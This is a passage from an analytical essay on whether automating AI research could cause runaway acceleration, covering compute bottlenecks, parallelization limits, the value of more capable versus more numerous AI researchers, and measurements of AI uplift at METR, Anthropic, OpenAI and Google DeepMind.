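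The weight of two thirds comes from the standard economic result that a company minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate consistent with this weight, in which researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They add that even if a company chooses its inputs imperfectly, its spending still reflects what it believes each input contributes.

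But present spending is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation, because the weights stay constant only if σ is exactly 1. In the table above, labour starts with a weight of 50 per cent. After a 900-fold increase in labour, its weight rises to 98 per cent if σ is 2.58 but falls to 0.1 per cent if σ is 0.5. Spending is also changing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

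### Can researchers manage with smaller experiments?

Three months before Ho and Whitfill's article, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought had argued that limited computing would matter much less. They gave labour a weight of one half. This difference in weight would not by itself keep the estimates above 1, since halving 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95. Their conclusion depends more on their decision to lower r by only a quarter when computing for experiments stops growing.

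They reasoned that the most important experiments use about as much computing as training a leading model, and that companies can run no more of these than before, because leading models have grown as fast as the supply of computing. Past progress therefore did not depend on a growing number of such experiments, so holding the number constant should slow progress little. Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate starts from the same premise. The premise implies that extra labour produced the past gains and can produce more if the weights are constant, but that extra labour achieves nothing if labour and experiments must grow together.

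Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews by the *AI 2027* forecasters, in which AI researchers thought that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow them by 40 per cent. This implies a weight for computing of about 0.22. With a weight of two thirds and no other diminishing returns, the same cut would slow them by 78 per cent. However, the researchers were guessing, and they may know little about how work would go with far less computing than a tenfold cut would leave.

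A simple calculation by Davidson and Houlden shows how much a fixed supply of computers could limit software progress, even on their more favourable assumptions. Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times faster, while having 30 times as many researchers makes it only 2.8 times faster, because they also duplicate each other's work. Yudkowsky's ranking likewise puts speed above numbers. Together, the two changes increase labour 900-fold but speed up progress only about 15-fold.

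Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on computing power mixed and list several ways to cope with a shortage. Researchers could choose experiments more carefully, learn to predict how large models will perform from smaller ones, use less computing power per experiment, or find improvements that need no experiments. Scaling laws already help with prediction, but small trials can miss methods that, like the Transformer, are mainly useful at large scale.

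Suppose, in Whitfill and Wu's model, that a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of its largest training run as from a full-scale one. It can then run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but if σ is below 1, this one-time gain only raises the ceiling on research effort. Removing the ceiling would require AI researchers to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, fast enough to keep up with their own growing numbers. More efficient algorithms would not be enough by themselves, because they increase what a company can do with a training run and with an experiment by the same proportion.

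Models that leave out experiments can therefore make an explosion look more likely than it is. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but he counted only the computing power that runs automated researchers and explicitly set aside the possibility that experiments would limit them.

### Work that has to happen in order

Research might still be slow even with unlimited computing power. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, begins by comparing research with factory production. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

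Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more research effort be used at the same time. It includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents, and simulators that let engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of research effort or the ability to use it all in parallel. The Jones equation leaves out the limit on parallel work.

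Trammell sees two obstacles in AI research. The first is that some steps in an experiment can't start until earlier ones finish, so with more chips, researchers can run more experiments at once but can't finish any of them sooner. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one. The second obstacle is coordination, because a million AI systems doing research must avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects these systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can share code and records without years of training. But that advantage might be a large one-time gain. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, which makes their ideas less varied.

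Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the ability to use researchers in parallel grows at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds.
- If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continuing acceleration.

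A simplified version of this model fits into the Jones equation. Suppose that each 1 per cent improvement in software raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by p per cent. If this number limits progress and p is below 1, progress accelerates only if p × r is above 1. With an r of 1.2, p must be above 0.83. Here p multiplies r, as labour's weight does in the Cobb–Douglas correction, and if both limits apply, r must be multiplied by both.

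Even when an explosion still occurs, it can come much later. With λ = 1, r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 18 months, efficiency reaches infinity in the equation after 13.7 years. If p is 0.9 and the limit applies from the start, this takes 33 years. If p is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last. No one has a good estimate of p. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data are of little use for predicting what happens when researchers become abundant.

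### Experiments that could give an answer

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. Random assignment would solve a problem with the company records, where richer companies have more computers and may also have better researchers. They also suggested testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford to do this at the largest scale.

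Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and computing power across teams inside an AI company. This would be expensive, so they offer two cheaper versions. A company could run the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey would probably detect an extreme case in which extra researchers are useless, but it could not settle much else. In the table above, doubling labour raises effort by 41 per cent if σ is 1 and by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58, a difference no manager could reliably detect. With 900 times the labour, the same two values raise effort 30-fold and 300-fold. An informative experiment would therefore have to change the ratio of labour to computing by a large factor. AI labour makes that practical, since a company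 can run a thousand copies of a model far more easily than it can hire a thousand people.

Trammell proposed a test in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. At some point, additional agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. Because the period is fixed, the test could separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements over time. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that researchers had "barely" studied this question. In September, Cunningham and colleagues listed only Whitfill and Wu's study as existing evidence on whether labour can replace experiments, and called its findings inconclusive.

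AI companies could also publish how they divide their computing power between running AI researchers and running experiments. As AI labour becomes cheaper, its share of the budget should rise if it can replace experiments and fall if it can't. OpenAI's 100-fold increase looks like evidence that it can, but OpenAI did not say how small the share was initially, and its models may have been replacing human programmers instead of experiments.

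## Is a more capable researcher worth more than additional copies?

An AI company can use better software either to run more AI researchers or to train more capable ones. Most models of an intelligence explosion include only the first option. In the substitution E = cA, better software means more researchers, each as capable as before. Forethought's 900-fold increase in research labour likewise consists of more copies that think faster.

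Copies are easier to count than ability, which has no agreed unit. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that counting copies is a weak measure, since even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. They could not tell whether this makes their estimate of r, the returns to research effort, too high or too low. Smarter researchers might be far more productive, which would raise r. But if software progress were measured by gains in ability instead of savings in computation, it might look slower, which would lower r.

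### Why Yudkowsky favoured better minds

Yudkowsky did not expect faster hardware to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion, despite his calculation about chips. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, for example, would mostly be more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers are usually short of thinking time rather than equipment.

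Yudkowsky's main example of how little extra people help, Kasparov's victory over "the World", is less convincing than it looks. He added in a later note that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the game. The team also played far better than its best individual member, so the extra people did help. And Yudkowsky blamed much of the inefficiency on people's inability to copy skills directly between minds, which AI systems could do. The returns on extra copies of an AI may therefore not be as poor as the returns on extra people.

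He based his case for ability on comparisons between brains. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thought better neural algorithms explained most of the difference in performance. Among humans, the correlation between brain size and measured IQ is only about 0.3. John von Neumann's brain was apparently less than twice the average size, yet von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person.

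Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient neural algorithms would have let the brain shrink and do the same work with less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concluded that better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. He acknowledged that this argument gives almost no information about the size of the return.

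One objection is that humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because language lets millions of people build on each other's discoveries. A species can acquire language only once, so an AI could not repeat that leap just by becoming smarter. Yudkowsky doubted that all such thresholds had been crossed, but conceded that growth records could hardly settle the question. He expected no strong data on the value of smarter researchers, and the evidence since then is indirect.

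### Training a better model or running a weaker one for longer

A developer can often get the same performance by training a model more as by using more computation each time a less well-trained model runs. The rate at which training computation can replace running computation gives a rough estimate of how many additional copies a more capable model is worth.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this rate for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. He then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training cut the search needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of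 one position.

In Hex, greater ability may amount to little more than greater quantity. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. Jones noted that the win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number won, because the stronger player would hold two thirds of the numbers. The match may be a coincidence, and it isn't exact. Ten times the computing power added about 500 Elo points, whereas the random draw implies 400.

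In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques for trading the compute used to train a model against the compute used to run it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports their rule of thumb that each technique can cut one of the two by about a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

How much training computation a developer can replace by running a model more depends on how easy the answers are to check. If checking is easy, a developer can run a weak model many times and keep the answer that works, and up to a million times as much computation for running the model could replace 1,000 times as much for training it. If checking is hard, the limit is a tenfold saving in training computation, which requires about 28 times as much for running. Extra copies of a weak researcher are therefore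 a better substitute for a strong one in writing a program that must pass a test than in choosing a research direction.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar rate for recent models, including reasoning models. To score 70 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, although he gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The ratio of total computation is probably lower, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less computation per token.

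Scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and larger models had a greater advantage on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark.

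A larger model can also reach the same performance with less computation. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters trained on ordinary answers matched one with 3 billion trained on written-out reasoning on general multiple-choice questions, using a fifth of the training computation. That figure presumably leaves out pre-training, which takes more computation for a larger model. The reasoning models also wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size.

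Ability has a further advantage when a company runs many copies, because the company trains the model once and every copy benefits. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for running. If multiplying training computation by some factor lets the company divide running computation by the same factor without losing performance, it can use 10 units for each, which lowers the total from 101 to 20. Shifting more computation to training after that would save nothing. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* adds that such trades work only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

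### The exponent γ

Cunningham and colleagues express the trade-off between ability and numbers as an exponent, γ (gamma):

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the computing power that runs AI researchers, and it determines how many copies work at once. C is their capability, defined as e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more point on the index therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by e^γ.

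They put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, based on the work of Villalobos and Atkinson. A short calculation gives the same range:

1. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the index.
2. The same increase replaces between 10 and 100 times as much running.
3. If 15 points are worth 10 times as many copies, γ is ln(10) ÷ 15, or 0.15. If they are worth 100 times as many, γ is 0.31.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. With γ at 0.15, one copy of the newer model is worth about 11 copies of the older one (e^2.4). With γ at 0.3, it is worth about 120 (e^4.8). Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, which is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies.

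At the bottom of the range, a tenfold gain in training efficiency is worth ten times as many researchers, so counting only copies does not distort the estimate of r. At the top, the same gain is worth a hundred times as many, which would double r. Forethought also doubled its estimate of r to allow for more capable AI.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that γ is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. The formula also assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower ability. Yudkowsky's chimpanzees are a counterexample, and so is any research problem that the older Claude could not solve no matter how many times it tried. The 16 points in the example correspond to just over a tenfold increase in training, which is about the limit of many of the known trades.

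### How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky also asked how steep the self-improvement curve would be near human level. He argued elsewhere that all human minds lie close together on the scale of possible minds. If they are also similarly difficult to engineer, AI should pass quickly from the level of a dull person to that of Einstein. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compared this idea with the history of AI, and the group later dated several of AI's crossings of the human range more carefully.

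| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, world-champion level | About 40 |
| Go | From beginner, before 1987, to best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | From beginner, about 1956, to best player, 1994 | About 38 |
| Backgammon | Roughly the same range as in chess | About 20 |
| Recognising images | From an untrained person to a trained one | 3 |

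The draughts dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, which gives at least 33 years as the safer figure. Programs then took another 13 years to reach perfect play. The backgammon figure is rough and comes from AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) says that computers had needed over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person.

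Average progress over decades can hide rapid progress at the end. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on informed guesses for the early years, because Go programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. The later record is clearer. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes how Go programs went in six months from never having won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

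The long crossings are evidence against the idea that the human range is too narrow to notice. They are much weaker evidence about how many years a future AI would need to cross it, because calendar time depends on human effort and hardware. Processors that double in speed every 18 months become about 100 million times faster in 40 years. AI training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year, increases by the same factor in 11 to 13 years. A single program can also cross the range very quickly once somebody has found a good method. Jones's networks went from random moves to almost perfect play on the nine-by-nine Hex board in just under three hours on one graphics card.

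Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems in programming, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours. The same models still fail most complex debugging problems. A research system can likewise be far above human level at one part of the job and well below it at another, so there may be no single moment when it crosses human level and the slope can be measured.

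### Unequal researchers

Human output varies a great deal even within one profession. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the most numerous. Programmers supposedly differ by about as much, though people dispute this. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.

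Experience, motivation and specialised skills all affect a researcher's output, and small advantages can multiply. Someone who is a third better than a colleague at each of eight stages of a project would produce about ten times as much, because 1.33 to the eighth power is about 10. So although human brains are very similar, the large gaps in output between researchers don't necessarily show that a small improvement in a mind brings a huge gain in output.

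A more basic problem, according to AI Impacts, is that differences in ability among people show how far most of them fall below the best, but very little about what a mind above the best could do. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if the best human brain were very hard to improve on. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. Forethought relied partly on studies of human productivity when it doubled r, so the same doubt applies to that adjustment.

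The gaps do matter for AI that reaches the top of the human range, because an AI company can run a thousand copies of its best model, which a laboratory cannot do with its best scientist. If Shockley's ratio held, each copy might do the work of ten of the laboratory's least productive researchers. A company could make this gain only once, and the gain would still depend on having enough computing power for experiments.

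None of this evidence measures how much faster research would go if researchers became more capable but their number stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to productivity. Comparing ability with numbers would also require giving a strong model and many copies of a weaker one the same open research problem, with equal computing power for running the models and for experiments. Repeating the test with more computing power would show whether the weaker copies ever catch up. If they never did, no value of γ could describe the difference.

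## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

In 2013 AI systems did hardly any AI research, so Yudkowsky had to infer the returns on reinvestment from chess programs, computer chips and brains. AI companies now use their existing models to help build new ones, by writing code, running experiments and finding faults. Researchers can therefore measure part of the feedback directly, by comparing what people achieve with and without AI. They call the ratio between the two "uplift", so someone with an uplift of 2 achieves twice as much with AI as without it.

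### Two trials with programmers

A randomised trial gives the most reliable comparison because tasks are assigned at random to be done with or without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, run at METR. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in established software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

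METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 per cent for the other 47. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown.

METR thinks the true effect was larger, because the programmers with the most to gain from AI often refused to work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. It concluded that the data were only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and began redesigning the study.

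An outside analyst looked for larger effects within the same data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports an overall speed-up of 6 per cent, rising to 12 per cent for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The programmer with the largest estimated benefit was 25 per cent faster. These figures suggest that METR's missing tasks mattered, but they can't show how much, because nobody timed those tasks.

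### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid having to ask people to give up AI, but they depend on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in a tenth of the time, but the chart might add little to the project.

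The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents estimated that the value multiplier had been 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 a year later.

METR had several reasons to doubt the higher answers. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

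Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, calls this plausible but says the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

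Anthropic's system card for the model, its April report on the model's abilities and risks, also gives the fourfold estimate. But according to the card, AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Both may be true, because research also needs computing power. If labour has the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill gave it, quadrupling labour makes research only 1.6 times as fast.

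### Code at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic says its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added in May.

Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in July 2026. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up these estimates for each working day of the 41 main contributors.

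| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 24 hours' worth of unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

The 2 per cent for the first quarter in the table amounts to two days of work, so the later quarters of 2025 are a better baseline, and the increase since then is large. The estimates of hours are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI regards them as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler.

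### Why more code is not as much more research

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have had someone spend four years on them, so it didn't gain four years of research.

METR (2026) gives this as one reason the time AI saves on a task overstates the gain in productivity. Another is that people use AI mainly on tasks where they expect it to help. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. And faster coding moves the delay to other steps, such as human review of code, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

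Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into an uplift for its researchers. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half:

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This formula gives code and other work constant weights, but the result hardly changes without that assumption. If extra code is of little use unless the researcher also does more of the other work, researchers would spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend more time coding, so AI need only have made it about 5 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91.

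Code quality makes more difference. METR's first trial gave a rough central estimate of 1.83 lines written by AI for each line a person would have written. If that ratio holds, the real increase was about 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa got an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His overall guess was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

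Anthropic has also tested parts of research other than writing code. It regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

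In a third test, of judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 51 per cent. This shows improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

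Agents may also run out of useful ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up NanoGPT training, the same task that contestants attempt in the speedrun. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People spent about $2,500 on each further 1 per cent improvement, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

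### Conflicting accounts from Google DeepMind

If AI is speeding up research as a whole, a company's models should improve faster than before, unless improvements are also getting harder to find. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by the news site Decrypt in October 2026, reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

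Google's leaders gave a different impression. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Business Insider story, quotes the co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that AI development at Google was accelerating and that the company was starting a self-improvement loop. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

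The disagreement is partly about what "self-improvement" means. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which can happen without any acceleration. AI might contribute a lot but only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and capability would then rise at a steady rate. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks later and may have had newer models in mind.

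Brin's evidence was the series of smaller Flash models that Google released before Gemini 4. In September Fortune (2026) had reported that Google released four of them in 106 days and was presenting this pace as a sign of self-improvement. But the best of them ranked only tenth on a widely used index of AI ability, and Google still hadn't released the larger model it had expected to release in June. Frequent releases are therefore weak evidence of faster progress. The capability index is better evidence because it measures what the models can do, although outsiders can't check it.

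### The three-term condition

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback was already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. This requires:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The three elasticities cover one round of feedback, from algorithms to capability to research effort and back to algorithms.

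- **Return to research: about 1.** This is r. Training efficiency triples each year, according to the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and so do staff and computing power for experiments.
- **Response of capability to efficiency: about 6.5.** Training that is 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since capability is e raised to that score, it rises by 6.5 per cent.
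- **Response of research to capability: unknown.** Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on this term, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

The other two terms multiply to 6.5, so the product of all three exceeds 1 only if the missing term is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to give Anthropic's research that gain.

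To compare this threshold with recent experience, they made a rough estimate:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. They took its uplift as 1.
2. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher.
3. Anthropic's staff more recently reported an uplift of 4.
4. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4) ÷ 16, or 0.087, which is about 9 per cent per point.

The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. For it to reach 1, the uplift over the same 16 points would have had to be nearly 12. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

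The 0.56 is a rough measured value for Yudkowsky's factor k. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, so an initial gain of 1 per cent grows to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 per cent. Feedback can matter a great deal even when k is below the threshold of 1. In the long run, with training compute fixed, the same growth in researchers and experiments would produce software progress 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback.

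### How much the result depends on its inputs

Changing one or two inputs moves the product well below 1 or to the other side of it.

| Change to the calculation | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2, as in METR's survey, instead of 4 | 0.28 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 in research | 0.31 |
| Training efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| Training efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
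| Tenfold efficiency growth and a labour weight of 0.55 | 0.65 |
| All of the fourfold uplift came from the last nine points | 1.0 |

The fourfold uplift is probably too high for this purpose. It comes from staff guesses about how much more they produce, but the formula uses the increase in total research effort, including computing power. Kwa cites an estimate that gives labour a weight of 0.55, which nearly halves the product. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead is for a different model, Opus 4.8.

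Anson Ho's guess that software progress is tenfold a year would raise the product above 1, while the 1.5-fold estimate for small training runs would lower it to 0.21. The return to research may also have fallen since 2024. OpenAI has devoted much more computing power to running AI models for internal coding, so research effort has probably grown faster.

The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the present figure could be much higher. According to Kwa, the code added per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, and 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. If uplift rose in the same way, most of it came from the latest models. This matters because a fourfold gain over nine points would be just enough to reach the threshold (last row of the table).

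The figure of 6.5 may be too high. It comes from comparing the scores of many models with their training compute. Unless the comparison controls for better algorithms, some of the gain from them is counted as a gain from compute. The figure would also be too high if the gains from better algorithms depend on larger training runs.

A high ECI score doesn't guarantee that a model can do an employee's work either. *Our latest work* describes how Epoch AI tested six models in November on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Earlier that month, Epoch AI had also changed how it calculates the index, so anyone updating the calibration would have to re-estimate both the 16-point gap and the 6.5.

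### What the economists asked companies to publish

Better estimates depend mostly on data that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues listed the data they wanted companies to release and the evidence that already existed.

| Request | Evidence available in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute of new models, including later stages of training | Little since 2024 |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Outside estimates of total staff |
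| Computing power for experiments, by research area and over time | Outside estimates for a few companies |
| Computing power that runs AI researchers | No spending figures, only OpenAI's reported 100-fold growth in the share for internal coding |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Outside estimates of computing costs, but no series over time |
| A randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity | Surveys of staff |
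| How well AI does on real training problems, alone and with people | Benchmarks and a few experiments |

Companies have since released only fragments of this information. Google's statements about its capability index and human involvement in code are relevant but provide none of the three terms. In November Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total doesn't separate research from serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate how fast research effort is growing.

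METR suggests that companies could at least improve their surveys by asking about value instead of speed, and by asking managers as well as the people doing the work. A randomised trial would be more convincing, but it would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent one. The interval for the new programmers in METR's second trial was far too wide for that, running from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Comparing models five ECI points apart would make the two rates easier to distinguish, because the gains would then be about 54 and 116 per cent. Researchers might also be more willing to work with an older model for a few weeks than with no AI at all.
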